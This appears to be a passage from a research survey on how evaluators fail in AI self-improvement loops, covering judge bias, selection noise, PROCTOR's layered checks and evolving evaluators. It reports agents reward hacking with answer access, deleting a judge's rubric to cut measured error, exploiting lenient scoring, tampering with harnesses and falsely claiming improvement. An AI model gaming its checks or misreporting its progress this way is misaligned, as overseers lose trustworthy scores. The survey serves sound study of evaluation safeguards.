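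In the coding study, commands that ran the agents' own test files ended with an error 19.8% of the time on tasks the agents went on to solve and 21.3% on tasks they failed. The difference was not statistically significant, so these errors were almost useless for predicting whether a fix would be wrong. Shared blind spots would produce this pattern, but so could other causes, since the figures include early runs on unfinished fixes and errors unrelated to the tests. Chen and colleagues did not count how often an agent's final tests passed while the benchmark's own tests failed, which would measure shared blind spots more directly.

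The shop could measure part of the problem itself. It would need a list of requirements written by someone who knows the business, and a refund agent that follows them. It could then make the agent break one requirement at a time and run the generated cases after each change. If the agent starts paying refunds in store credit and no case fails, the tests have missed that requirement. This would not reveal requirements that the list's author also forgot.

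## How does the score go wrong when an optimizer pursues it?

A faulty test case does little harm if the shop uses it once to measure its refund agent, because the pass rate comes out only slightly too high or too low. It does more harm when a loop uses it to choose among many rewrites, because the loop keeps the rewrites that score best, including any that score well only because of the fault.

### Why the errors don't average out

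Some errors in a score are random. If the shop ran one prompt through its 50 cases many times, the lucky and unlucky runs would roughly cancel out. But a loop tests several prompts and keeps the one with the highest score, so it tends to keep a prompt whose score was raised by luck.

Suppose the meta-agent writes four new prompts that are no better than the old one. Each has a 60% chance of passing any case, so each passes 30 of the 50 on average. But the highest score of the four will average between 33 and 34. In a typical round, the loop would report three or four extra passes although nothing had improved. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value.

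*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports experiments in which a small Qwen model wrote four new instructions per round for tasks such as sorting banking queries. The winning instruction's lead was larger on the cases used to choose it than on held-out cases, by about as much as a statistical model of random noise predicts. The gap is larger when there are few cases. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026) describes an optimizer that picked its best prompt using only 24 tasks and a judge whose scores varied from run to run. The paper acknowledges that selection inflated the winning prompt's score.

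More test cases reduce this kind of error. With 200 cases instead of 50, the winner's score in the example would be too high by about 3.5 percentage points instead of 7. But more cases don't help when the evaluator makes the same mistake every time. Suppose the shop's judge reads only the agent's messages and passes half of the failed refunds in which the agent sounds confident. Prompt A handles 70% of requests correctly and sounds cautious, so it scores 70%. Prompt B handles only 60% correctly but always sounds confident, so it scores 80%. The loop will choose B, and testing on 5,000 cases would only make that choice more certain.

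A longer search also has more chances to find such a prompt. If one rewrite in 50 benefits from the judge's mistake, a person who tries five rewrites has about a 10% chance of finding one. A loop that tries 100 has an 87% chance, and its acceptance rule will favour that rewrite. In a controlled coding experiment, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that picking the candidate with the highest judge score was enough to exploit the judge, even though the selection process couldn't see the correct answers.

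AIDE²'s rate of reward hacking fell during a loop that graded programs on private data, so pursuing a score doesn't always increase reward hacking. The effect depends on which errors the score contains and how easily a rewrite can exploit them.

### PROCTOR and its ten sets of tests

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes many such errors from several months of running loops in production. The loops rewrote prompts for agents that review contracts and check compliance with company policies, and for a judge that rates code. They used ten suites, or sets of test cases:

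| Work | Suites | Cases in each | How the loop scored the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Marking up contracts; contract analysis | 100; 47 | A judge checked the agent's work against written statements about what it should contain |
| Compliance | Co-employment risk; template completeness; deliverables language; scope misclassification; defined terms; unresolved edits; policy placement | 9 to 19 | Separate scores for the agent's decision, the text it flagged and its reasons |
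| Code quality | One suite | 54 code directories | Comparison of the judge's ratings, from 1 to 5, with reference ratings |

This is a field report by one author, and nobody else can repeat the measurements because the systems are private. Wahi took each pass rate from a single run. Repeating a suite usually changed the result by no more than one case, but in the smallest suite one case changes the pass rate by 11 percentage points. Engineers rated only 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model tuned to match their ratings labelled the other 39. All the agents and judges came from one family of models. The report is therefore good evidence that these failures can happen, but not of how common they are.

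Wahi's response was PROCTOR, a design that divides the meta-agent's work so that no component can both propose a change and apply it:

- The **Critic** reads failed cases and diagnoses the cause. It may not write any of the new prompt.
- The **Optimizer** turns the diagnosis into a small edit, but cannot test or apply it.
- The **Teacher** is a judge that grades the text of the edit, for example on whether it would help with new cases. It cannot change the edit.
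- The **Orchestrator** runs the tests, applies approved edits and keeps the records. It is the only one of the four with tools.

The Orchestrator runs mechanical checks on each edit before the Teacher sees it. It applies the edit only if the edit passes these checks and the Teacher approves, so the Teacher cannot overrule a mechanical rejection. The Orchestrator then runs the agent again and keeps the edit if the pass rate on the search set is at least as high as before. An edit that makes no difference to the pass rate can therefore stay in the prompt.

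When an edit fails a check, the Optimizer gets the reason and can try again. It has up to three attempts for each type of rejection before the Orchestrator abandons the round and restores the last good prompt.

### Four ways the score was wrong

Wahi recorded eleven kinds of failure and sorted them into four classes:

| Class | Example |
|---|---|
| Judge bias | A program kept reserving memory without releasing it, which would eventually crash it. The judge rated its robustness 4 out of 5, and a human expert rated it 1. |
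| Harness and metric failures | An edit changed the format of an agent's output. The agent's answers were correct, but the scoring program crashed because it expected the old format. |
| Wrong reference answers | A program that imported human reviews labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked mandatory tax clauses. The agent noticed the omission, and the judge marked it wrong. |
| Reward hacking | Agents with access to the expected answers scored 100% on the 47 contract-analysis cases. Without that access, the score was 68.1%. |

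Because the contract was mislabelled, the loop treated the correct finding about the tax clauses as a mistake and removed the tax rules from the agent's prompt. The agent's score went up, but it became worse at the job. If Wahi had used the suite only to measure the agent, the wrong label would have just lowered its score by one mark.

In another run, the loop found a weakness in the judge without the help of a faulty label. After a rewrite, the judge accepted the agent's reasons in 80.0% of cases, up from 23.1%, but the agent was no better at identifying defects. Wahi attributes the whole increase to changes in wording.

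Reward hacking affected six suites, on which agents with access to the answers scored 100% while their real scores ranged from 35.3% to 88.9%. An agent that failed most of its cases therefore looked as good as one that passed nearly all of them. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Zhang and Shao, 2026) reports from published runs of several systems that agents that can edit their own harness may also tamper with the evaluation.

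### How deleting a rubric improved the score

One of the harness failures happened in an early version of the loop that rewrote the code-quality judge's instructions. The loop was meant to bring the judge's ratings closer to the reference ratings, and it measured success by mean absolute error, the average distance between the two. If the judge gives a program 5 and the reference rating is 3, the error for that program is 2.

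The failure took five steps:

1. The optimizer replaced the judge's entire rubric with a placeholder.
2. With no rubric to follow, the judge wrote ordinary prose that didn't contain the required ratings.
3. The program that read the judge's output couldn't find any ratings, so it entered a default of 3 for every quality without reporting a problem.
4. These 3s were closer to the human ratings than the original judge's scattered 4s and 5s, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.
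5. The acceptance rule selected the prompt with the missing rubric as the best candidate.

A small made-up example shows how a constant rating can beat a useful judge:

| | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | |
| Generous judge | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 1.00 |
| Default rating | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |

The generous judge ranks all the programs correctly, and subtracting one point from its ratings would make them perfect. The default rating can't distinguish the best program from the worst, but it has a lower error. The loop could have caught the failure by counting how many of the judge's answers it couldn't read, or by checking whether the ratings varied.

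Wahi writes that only a human audit caught the deleted rubric, but also lists it among 13 cases that PROCTOR's automatic checks rejected or reversed. It is unclear whether those checks would have stopped it without the audit.

Ordinary code caused this failure, so replacing every judge with a program would not have prevented it. Another of Wahi's mechanical scores had a similar weakness. It compared the passage an agent flagged with the one a human had flagged, and passed the agent only if the two shared at least half of the distinct words that appeared in either. If the human flagged 40 distinct words and the agent quoted only the 18 that mattered, the agent scored 18/40, or 0.45, and failed.

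### Six rounds of work on the judge

The obvious response to a biased judge is to give it better instructions. Wahi tried this with the code-quality judge in a separate loop, whereas some systems change the evaluator while it is guiding improvements to an agent. The table below gives the number of directories on which the judge exactly matched the reference rating, calculated from Wahi's percentages:

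| Round | Change | Exact matches out of 54 | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 25 (46.3%) | 0.67 |
| 2 | Stricter definitions, to make the judge less generous | 24 (44.4%) | 0.69 |
| 3 | Maximum scores for server code with memory leaks | 25 (46.3%) | 0.69 |
| 4 | Step-by-step verification | 24 (44.4%) | 0.65 |
| 5 | Maximum scores for interface code with a similar defect | 23 (42.6%) | 0.72 |
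| 6 | Reasons before the score | 28 (51.9%) | 0.57 |

Four rounds of changes to the instructions did not increase exact matches. In round 6, Wahi kept the rubric's wording and made the judge write its reasons before its score. According to Wahi, a judge that gives its score first will write reasons to justify that score. Writing the reasons first stops the judge from basing them on the score, whereas it can ignore advice in a rubric.

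Wahi reports a gain of 9.3 percentage points from the new output order, measured from round 5. Compared with the original judge, the gain was 5.6 points, or three directories. That is a small difference for a single run, and a model produced most of the reference ratings. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026), which uses Wahi's result as an example, notes that the result doesn't prove that rubric changes generally fail or that changing the output order generally corrects judge bias.

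The judge was also overfitted to the examples used to tune it. It matched 80% of the ratings on a tuning set of 15 directories, but the same prompt matched 51.9% across all 54. If the 15 were part of the 54, the judge matched 16 of the remaining 39, or 41%. Some of that drop could come from differences in how the reference ratings were made, if engineers rated the tuning set and the model labelled the rest.

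Another possible solution is to make the judge solve the task before it grades other answers. In the coding experiment in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, this stopped selection from exploiting the judge. On a task that the judge couldn't solve, it made the results worse, because the judge compared candidates with its own wrong answer. *Competence, Not Accuracy* (2026) similarly argues that without a reference answer, a judge's ability to evaluate answers is limited by its ability to produce them. This is a serious problem for a loop meant to make agents better than the model that judges them.

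A judge's overall agreement with humans can also mislead developers. Suppose the refund shop's judge gives high scores to replies about simple requests and low scores to replies about difficult ones. Human graders may do the same, so the judge agrees with them fairly often. But the loop has to pick the better of two replies to the *same* request, and the judge may be poor at that. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found this weakness in judges with moderate overall agreement. Coarse rating scales made it worse by producing ties in about 67% of pairwise comparisons.

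### Five layers of checks

Wahi's conclusion is that judges should give advice and mechanical checks should have the final word. PROCTOR has five layers of protection:

1. **Isolation.** The task agent runs in an environment without saved answers or results from earlier tests.
2. **Restricted roles.** The Critic, Optimizer and Teacher have no tools and see only cases from the search set. They start each round with no memory of earlier rounds.
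3. **Checks on the edit.** An edit may normally add one example and change two instructions. It may not tell the agent to open files, search or run commands, and the prompt must keep its required output format.
4. **Held-out cases.** The Orchestrator sets these aside at the start. The other components never see them, and the Orchestrator records only the overall pass rate.
5. **Impossible cases.** The suite contains a case that no honest agent can pass.

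The last layer is a test case that an honest agent can't pass. The first was a contract-analysis case whose faulty reference answer accidentally required the agent to report an ordinary full stop as a serious violation. Agents with access to the answers passed it, which exposed them. Wahi now plants such cases on purpose. With one among 47 cases, an honest agent can pass at most 46, or 97.9%, so a score of 100% triggers an investigation. This can reveal cheating by a method nobody anticipated, but it can miss an agent that has only some of the answers. Wahi acknowledges that an agent could also fail the impossible case deliberately.

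Over about 50 rounds, the automatic checks rejected or reversed 13 changes. Six had lowered the pass rate, one of them from 88.9% to 33.3%. The Teacher had read and approved all six, so its review missed problems that testing caught. Of the other seven, three would have told the agent to use tools, two added too many examples, and the last two were the deleted rubric and a run that passed an impossible case.

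Not all the rejections prevented harm. Both rejections for too many examples happened because the Optimizer's instructions allowed three new examples while the mechanical check allowed only one. Isolation also caused an agent to run out of time in four cases, because it had no file access but its prompt still told it to read a file. An instruction not to read the file fixed two of these cases when added at the end of the section, and a more forceful version at the top fixed all four.

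### What the checks still miss

PROCTOR's greatest remaining weakness is that its final test often depends on a judge. In the two contract suites, the pass rate is the share of cases that a judge accepts. An edit that appeals to this judge without improving the agent's work can meet the limits on length and format and raise the pass rate. Neither the mechanical checks nor held-out cases graded by the same judge would catch such an edit.

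The Teacher can also be misled. During retries, the Optimizer still has the Teacher's earlier objections, so its third draft may be a better edit or may only be better at satisfying the Teacher. Wahi limits the number of attempts partly for this reason. Two other judge errors remain unsolved. A judge may treat trivial defects as more important than serious ones, as when one failed an agent that caught an illegal three-year contract term but missed a stray semicolon. A judge may also reject correct reasons because they are phrased differently from the reference answer.

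The held-out sets are also very small. PROCTOR doesn't create one for a suite with fewer than 20 cases, so none of the seven compliance suites has one. In the largest suite, one round of improvement raised the pass rate by 11.1 points on 81 search cases and by 10.5 points on 19 held-out cases. Wahi considers this the only result that supports a claim about new cases, but 10.5 points on 19 cases is only two more passes. A disappointing held-out result triggers a warning but doesn't stop the Orchestrator from keeping the edit.

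In that same run, diagnosing the failures, writing the edit and grading it took about 15,000 tokens, while testing the agent took about 45 million. Cheap mechanical checks can therefore save money by rejecting bad edits before the tests begin. When the evaluator is faulty, the loop spends nearly all of its tokens on producing unreliable scores.

### When an agent judges its own progress

The simplest evaluator is the agent's own opinion of its work. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes a web service whose agent accepted its own work in all 57 rounds it evaluated over about six weeks, while visits, sign-ups and payments stayed flat or at zero.

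Park and Choi then tested self-assessment in a controlled experiment. An agent edited a website's sign-up pages to attract more sign-ups from simulated users. The simulator calculated the number of sign-ups from four features, namely whether there was a clear button, the size of the page, the number of steps and the length of the text. The agent could not access the simulator. The researchers compared three ways of deciding whether to keep a change:

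- Self-assessment relied on the agent's claim that the change was an improvement.
- A judge running on a stronger model read the pages, the changes and its own past decisions, but not the number of sign-ups.
- An external check kept a change only if the simulated sign-ups increased.

Each method had three runs of six rounds. The pages started with an average of 33.3 sign-ups:

| Evaluator | Unhelpful changes accepted | Helpful changes accepted | Highest sign-ups | Final sign-ups |
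|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 100% | 100% | 95.0 | 76.7 |
| Stronger judge | 40% | 63% | 100.0 | 86.7 |
| External check | 0% | 100% | 113.0 | 113.0 |

The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 rounds, but 56% of its changes failed to increase sign-ups. In one self-assessed run, it described all six of its changes as improvements. The first three raised sign-ups from 33 to 104, but sign-ups fell to 91 after it added an endorsement, an email box and a testimonial.

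The judge did better because it rejected many harmful changes, but it also rejected over a third of the helpful ones. It could detect a page's size and text length but could not predict how the simulated users would react to them. For example, it approved a new banner and list of benefits that reduced sign-ups by 23.

Park and Choi repeated the experiment with a task whose success was visible in the pages, for example in whether they had an email box and exactly three steps. The judge no longer accepted any unhelpful changes, but half of the changes that self-assessment accepted were still unhelpful. The judge's earlier mistakes therefore came largely from missing information, and a stronger model with the same information might not have avoided them.

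The external check has a perfect record in the table by definition, because the number of sign-ups determined both its decisions and the correct answer. In a more informative test, the agent was told only whether the check had accepted its change, not the number of sign-ups. The final result was 110.0 sign-ups, compared with 113.0 with full feedback, so most of the benefit seems to have come from rejecting bad changes.

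Park and Choi describe the work as a preliminary draft. They used one agent model and three runs per method, and they chose how the simulated users would respond. They also changed their definition of a false improvement. The original definition counted only changes with exactly zero effect. Under it, all three methods had an error rate of zero on the main task, because every unhelpful change the methods accepted had reduced sign-ups. The simulator also gave precise results immediately. Real sign-ups take time to arrive and vary by chance, so a check that accepts every increase would sometimes accept one that was due to chance.

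The external check could also reward the wrong thing. In one round, the agent removed the step that asked users to verify their email addresses. Sign-ups rose, which the external check would count as an improvement. The judge rejected the change because it would bring in unverified accounts, and many website owners would agree.

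## Can the evaluator be improved along with the agents?

A website owner who noticed the unverified accounts could improve the check by counting only verified sign-ups. But the scores from earlier rounds would still include unverified accounts, so comparing an old page's score with a new one's would be misleading.

Keeping the same evaluator also causes problems. A loop can keep exploiting the evaluator's faults, or the agents can reach its maximum score. In *The Red Queen Gödel Machine*, Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues (2026) ran a loop that improved an agent for writing research papers, with a fixed AI reviewer as the evaluator. By the end, the reviewer accepted all 75 validation papers, so its score could no longer distinguish better writers from worse ones. Humans had accepted only half of the real papers in the same experiment.

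### Comparing scores from two evaluators

Suppose the refund shop's judge passes some replies that promise a refund without paying it. Under this judge, prompt A passes 40 of 50 cases. The shop then corrects the judge, and the next prompt, B, passes 34 under the corrected version.

| | Original judge | Corrected judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A | 40 | 28 |
| Prompt B | not tested | 34 |

If the loop compares the recorded scores, 40 and 34, it will keep A. But 12 of A's passes were empty promises, and under the corrected judge B is ahead by six. Conversely, if a correction makes the judge more generous, a new prompt can look like an improvement when it is no better than the old one.

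The shop can get the score of 28 without running prompt A again, because the corrected judge can score the 50 saved traces. If the shop had changed the test cases, it would have to run A again. Rescoring makes the comparison fair but doesn't show that the corrected judge is right.

### How the Red Queen Gödel Machine replaces its evaluators

The system's name comes from a hypothesis in biology that species must keep adapting because their competitors evolve too. It builds on the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which chooses which versions to edit based on the results of their whole families. Each version is a codebase that contains task agents, evaluators and a meta-agent. An evaluator is a language model with instructions and code for judging a task agent's work, such as a reviewer that accepts or rejects papers. The meta-agent can edit all of these, including itself, but not the program that runs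 the search and records the scores.

For papers, the search works like this:

1. The program freezes one reviewer, which grades every writer until the next checkpoint.
2. The program picks a promising version, and the meta-agent edits its codebase. The edit can change the writer, the reviewer or code that both use.
3. The frozen reviewer grades papers by the new version's writer. Separately, the program tests the new version's reviewer on real papers with known accept or reject decisions. Iacob and colleagues call this labelled set the *anchor*.
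4. At the checkpoint, the reviewer with the best anchor score takes over. The current reviewer stays if there is a tie.
5. If the reviewer changes, the program deletes every score that depended on the old one. It keeps the papers themselves and any scores that didn't depend on that reviewer.
6. When the search returns to an earlier writer, the new reviewer grades that writer's saved papers.

The checkpoints come after 1, 2, 4, 8 evaluations and so on, which keeps the total number of rescored results to at most twice the number of evaluations in the run. If the checkpoints were evenly spaced, that total could grow with the square of the run's length.

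The anchor score in step 4 is a cautious estimate of accuracy. If a reviewer gets *S* papers right and *F* wrong, its score is the 5th percentile of a Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*) distribution. A reviewer that is right on 9 of 10 papers gets about 0.64, while one that is right on 80 of 100 gets about 0.73 and would win. A replacement can still be less accurate than the reviewer it displaces. Iacob and colleagues prove that the loss is at most 2η if each estimate is within η of the reviewer's true accuracy on the anchor, so with errors of up to 3 percentage points, the replacement could be 6 points worse. The proof covers only accuracy on the anchor, not on the papers that the agents write.

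### Results with changing evaluators

The baseline combined the Huxley-Gödel Machine's search with the editable codebase from Hyperagents and kept its evaluators fixed. Most runs used GPT-5.5, and the DeepSWE runs used GPT-6 Astra.

| Task | Anchor for the evaluator | Measure | Fixed evaluators | Red Queen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE, software engineering | Patches that passed or failed the benchmark's tests | Held-out tasks solved | 75.0% | 82.1% |
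| Polyglot, programming exercises | Code changes that were accepted or rejected in review | Held-out tasks solved | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Research papers | Accept or reject decisions on real papers | Papers accepted by four AI reviewers | 21.8% | 40.5% |
| Olympiad proofs | Human grades | Average grade out of 7 from three AI graders | 3.73 | 4.33 |

The coding results are the easiest to trust because program tests determined them, but the differences are small, at two tasks out of 28 on DeepSWE and three out of 166 on Polyglot.

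Better reviewing is also unlikely to have produced the DeepSWE gain. The loop replaced its code reviewer 11 times, and the reviewers before the last one accepted between 82% and 100% of the failing patches they saw, so they gave the search almost no information. The last reviewer accepted only 21% of failing patches, but it also rejected most of the correct ones. The loop had written its best coder after three replacements, well before the last reviewer took over. Most of the accepted edits changed code that the coder and reviewer shared, so work on the reviewer may have helped the coder directly. Chance could also explain a gain of two tasks.

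The papers and proofs had no program tests, so panels of AI judges scored them. Ren and colleagues recommend using a different judge for the final report from the one that guided the loop, but one judge on each panel came from the Red Queen run itself. Without that judge's scores, the writer keeps its advantage, at 43.7% compared with 25.7%. The prover still beats the baseline by 4.03 to 3.60, but it no longer beats a human-built prover, which scored 4.08. The other judges also disagreed widely, with one accepting 5% of the Red Queen writer's papers and another accepting 86%. No human expert graded the papers or proofs.

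A separate experiment on proofs used a smaller budget. When the grader guiding the search could be replaced, the best grader matched human grades on 67.3% of 548 items. In a control run, the meta-agent could still edit graders, but a fixed grader guided the search, and the best grader matched 65.7%. This difference is well within the uncertainty. The prover scored 3.60 with replacement and 3.05 in the control run, but those confidence intervals also overlap heavily. A loop may therefore be able to develop a good evaluator without using it to guide the search.

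### The limits of the anchor

Agents write the Red Queen system's evaluators, but the human decisions and test results in its anchor determine which evaluators replace the old ones. If those decisions or results are biased, the system will select evaluators that share the bias. Iacob and colleagues acknowledge that even a good anchor limits evaluators to its own standard.

They tried to go beyond the anchor by adding papers it didn't contain. The baseline's reviewer accepted AI-written papers 1.4 to 1.9 times as often as human-written ones, so in the Red Queen run, a quarter of each new reviewer's score came from rejecting AI papers that its predecessor had accepted. The resulting reviewer accepted 32% of human papers and 29% to 31% of AI papers, but its accuracy on human papers was 80%, compared with 88% for the baseline's reviewer. The method assumes that every AI paper in this pool deserves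 rejection. Equal acceptance rates are also fair only if the AI papers are about as good as the human ones, which nobody checked.

In *Verify by Doing*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to improve an evaluator without labeled data. Their system works on one task at a time and lets the evaluator inspect files and application data. In a budgeting task, an early evaluator checked only the spreadsheet's labels and headers, while a later one read the expense and revenue cells so that the program could recalculate the totals. A fixed AI reviewer compares the old and new evaluators' reports on the same pieces of work twice, in opposite orders, and the new evaluator takes over only if it wins both times.

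On 600 office-automation tasks, the full Red Queen method solved 37.0%, compared with 35.4% when the evaluator couldn't change and 33.7% without the method's anchor. The gain from changing the evaluator was smaller than the typical variation between runs. Another search method solved 42.6% when it had access to the benchmark's real scores, so outside information was still valuable. The Red Queen method also still depends on a fixed judge, which now grades the evaluators.

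### Repairing the rules of the Infinity Machine

People often have to correct an evaluator after the loop has started. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a research agent for problems whose answers a program can check, such as finding a smaller quantum circuit. Agents can propose changes to their own prompts, tools and memory, but can't edit the scoring programs. Ganesan, the system's only operator, wrote and repaired those programs for most of the problems.

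Agents exploited lenient scoring four times, usually within one round. One rule undercounted the size of a solution, another gave an unconfirmed result more credit than a confirmed one, and two versions of a referee for astronomical data rewarded doubtful signals. Ganesan tightened the rules each time. In eight of the 39 runs that had appeared to improve on their starting solution, some or all of the gain came from scoring that Ganesan later corrected.

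These corrections show why the agents shouldn't have the final say over their evaluator. Each one took away points that the agents had been earning, so a loop that keeps whatever raises the score would have rejected it. The agents could still help find the faults. In two of the four incidents, they had described the loophole in their reports before Ganesan found it in the scores.

Some repairs to an evaluator need very little rescoring. On a chip-design task, the score reached its maximum once a design used half the original's energy, and both agents passed that point in their first run. Ganesan changed the scale to reward further savings. The system now saves the raw energy measurements and calculates scores from them when needed, so a change of scale updates every earlier score. Recalculating the scores wouldn't help if the measurements themselves were wrong.

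In three later runs, agents also chose the problem and wrote the scoring program. Before the search, the system tested this program on examples with known results, and another agent tried to fool it. Another agent checked the final answer without seeing the scoring program. In one run, the goal was a sorting network with fewer comparisons than the record of 180, but the agent that wrote the scoring program had reversed the scale. A network with 186 comparisons scored 1, the record scored 0.455, and one with 179 would have scored 0.364. None of the checks caught this because they tested whether the program accepted valid networks, not whether it scored better ones higher. The mistake did no damage because no agent found a better network. Ganesan had made the same mistake by hand on the chip task but noticed it before any agent ran. Scoring two solutions of known quality and checking that the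 better one scores higher would catch both mistakes.

The system tried to improve its own harness, with little effect. It accepted no changes, and it rejected one set of notes because they doubled the cost, even though they raised its test score from 0.927 to 0.944. Ganesan made the changes to the harness that mattered most.

### A robot that learned its evaluator's mistakes

*What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) also let only people change the evaluator. Coding agents rewrote a simulated kitchen robot's skills over 123 rounds, but the robot never succeeded at its main task, which was to put condiments on the top shelf of a fridge.

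Errors in the evaluator shaped what the agents worked on. At first, the condiments were out of the robot's view, but the evaluator's diagnosis omitted this, so the agents kept adjusting how the robot chose among similar visible objects. Once people corrected the diagnosis, the agents asked for a model that could choose new viewpoints, fixed a bug in it and built a skill for looking around. After that, out-of-view targets no longer caused the robot to fail.

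The evaluator also misjudged the arm's reach. It counted an object as reachable if it lay within a sphere around the base of the arm. The agents learned to improve the robot's parking score by parking it so that the object was almost exactly on the sphere's surface. In hundreds of recorded successes, the object was within a millimetre of this limit, but the arm couldn't complete the grasps that followed.

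People made 113 repairs to the evaluator and related parts such as the tests, the memory and the description of the robot's body. The loop accepted about half as many skill changes. One repair made old evidence expire when the evaluator behind it changed, for much the same reason that the Red Queen system deletes old scores. The robot's vision models were also an obstacle, because they couldn't tell which shelf was the top one. This was a single run in which Wang also changed the agents' model and its reasoning effort, so it doesn't show how much each problem contributed.

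Preventing the agents from editing the evaluator stopped them from loosening it, but a person then had to make every repair. The agents were often good at finding faults. When they declined to change a skill and explained why, they often pointed to a real error in the evaluation.

Wang suggests letting agents propose changes to the evaluator, then replaying the saved records to see which past decisions would change and why. If an agent at the refund shop proposed a judge that reversed 5 of the last 60 decisions, a person could read those traces and see whether the new judge was right. Wang hasn't tested this idea. It would miss any error that the old and new judges share, because those decisions wouldn't change.

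## How much of the measured gain survives on new tasks?

Even a correct evaluator can make a loop look more successful than it is. Suppose the refund shop grades every run accurately, and its score climbs from 30 to 45 of the 50 cases. The rise can come from three sources:

- The new agent handles refunds better.
- The loop made more attempts at each case and counted any success.
- The new harness suits these 50 cases, because of a lucky selection or because it contains rules that apply only to them.

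Extra attempts can have a large effect. An agent with a 60% chance of passing each case will pass 99% of cases at least once in five attempts (1 − 0.4⁵), with no change to its harness. The real figure would be lower because some cases are much harder than others.

| Source of the higher score | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Give the original harness the same number of attempts and the same feedback (a matched-budget comparison) |
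| Fitting to the search set | Compare the gain on the search set with the gain on held-out cases |
| A better agent | Run the old and new harnesses equally often on held-out cases |

### Rewriting the harness or just trying again

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, made these comparisons on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. Their starting harness gave the model a single tool, for running commands. Each method then got five attempts per task:

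- Parallel sampling runs the starting harness five times, and the model picks the attempt it thinks is best.
- Sequential refinement gives each attempt a summary of the previous one and keeps the last.
- Harness evolution runs all the tasks, has a meta-agent rewrite one shared harness and repeats. The researchers used an existing loop called AHE for this.
- Harness scaling rewrites a separate harness for each task.

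In the first experiment, nobody told the models or the meta-agent which attempts had passed. The percentages of tasks solved, averaged over two runs, were:

| Method | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting harness, one attempt | 69.9 | 75.3 | 59.4 | 68.2 |
| Parallel sampling | 74.7 | 79.2 | 62.9 | 72.3 |
| Sequential refinement | 73.0 | 73.0 | 61.8 | 69.3 |
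| Harness evolution | 71.4 | 69.7 | 61.3 | 67.4 |
| Harness scaling | 76.0 | 78.1 | 61.2 | 71.8 |

The rewritten shared harness did no better than the original, while retrying tasks and choosing an answer solved three or four more. This setting is hard for a loop because the meta-agent had to guess which runs had failed, and the program adopted the last harness without comparing scores.

In the second experiment, each method received the benchmark's test results for its attempts. Parallel sampling also used them to choose its answer from five attempts, returning one that passed if any did, so its score of 82.0% is the share of tasks it solved at least once. Harness evolution's score of 69.7% is for one attempt per task, compared with 67.6% for the starting harness.

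On the like-for-like measure of at least one success in five attempts, harness evolution solved 79.0% of tasks, harness scaling 85.6% and sequential refinement 87.1%. Rewriting the shared harness was about 3 points worse than repeating the original one, much less than the 12-point difference between 69.7% and 82.0%. The five-attempt scores don't predict how an agent will do in real use, because a new customer's request doesn't come with a test that shows which of five replies is correct.

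### The same loop on held-out tasks

Comparing the two methods on the same tasks with a matched budget leaves out the main attraction of a better harness, which is that the shop can reuse it. A rewritten harness needs one run for each new customer, instead of the five that parallel sampling needs. Rewriting would be worthwhile even if it only equalled parallel sampling in that comparison, as long as the gain carried over to new requests.

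Wang and colleagues tested this by dividing the benchmark into 45 training tasks, 10 validation tasks for choosing a harness and 34 test tasks. The meta-agent saw the test results for the training tasks. On the 34 test tasks, the starting harness and the chosen harness both averaged 63.2%. With the chosen harness, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 1.2 points, GPT-5.4 didn't change and GPT-5.4 mini lost 1.4 points. Each task was run twice, so one attempt out of 68 is worth about 1.5 points, which is more than either change. Doubling the budget for Claude Opus 4.6 didn't help.

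The researchers conclude that the loop overfits severely, but a simpler explanation is that it found few improvements at all. In the earlier experiment, its single-attempt gain on the search tasks themselves was only 2.1 points, so there was little gain to lose on new tasks. The test could also have missed a modest gain, since 5 points on 34 tasks is fewer than two tasks, and ten validation tasks allow only a rough comparison of harnesses.

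The meta-agent's edits were mostly sensible instructions to produce output early, copy fragile files before changing them and check the task's requirements before finishing. The agent still kept failing a group of hard tasks. The edits for single tasks were much narrower, covering details such as which version of a program to install or how one dataset stores its text. Wang and colleagues suspect that the harness has little effect on Terminal-Bench results, because a capable model with a command line can already solve most of the tasks it will ever solve.

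### Rewriting a harness during a long game

They therefore tried two sets of games in which the agent has more to discover. ARC-AGI-3 consists of visual puzzle games without instructions. On each level, the score is the square of the human's number of actions divided by the agent's, with a cap slightly above 1, so an agent that needs twice as many actions gets a quarter of the credit. The agent started from VISTA, a harness built for such games, and had 2,000 actions per game. The average scores over 25 games were:

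| What the agent could rewrite while playing | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 43.3 | 21.1 |
| Its notes | 59.3 | 25.9 |
| Its notes, skills, tools and automatic rules | 77.5 | 38.2 |

In one game, GPT-5.6 Terra cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions when it could only keep notes. When it could also write tools, it wrote one to match symbols on the screen, and it cleared all six levels in 256 actions. On five longer games from another benchmark, EdgeBench, rewriting the harness raised the average best score from 48.3 to 54.7 with Claude Opus 4.8 and from 45.9 to 49.8 with GPT-5.4.

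These gains are much larger than chance would usually produce, and they show that a rewritten harness can beat further attempts with a fixed one. On ARC-AGI-3, however, the budget counted moves in the game but not writing or running analysis tools, so the methods may have used different amounts of computing. The agent also built each harness for one game and was scored on that same game. Its tools had to work on later levels, which is a limited form of transfer, but nobody tried them on a different game.

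### DarwinX and the score to compare with

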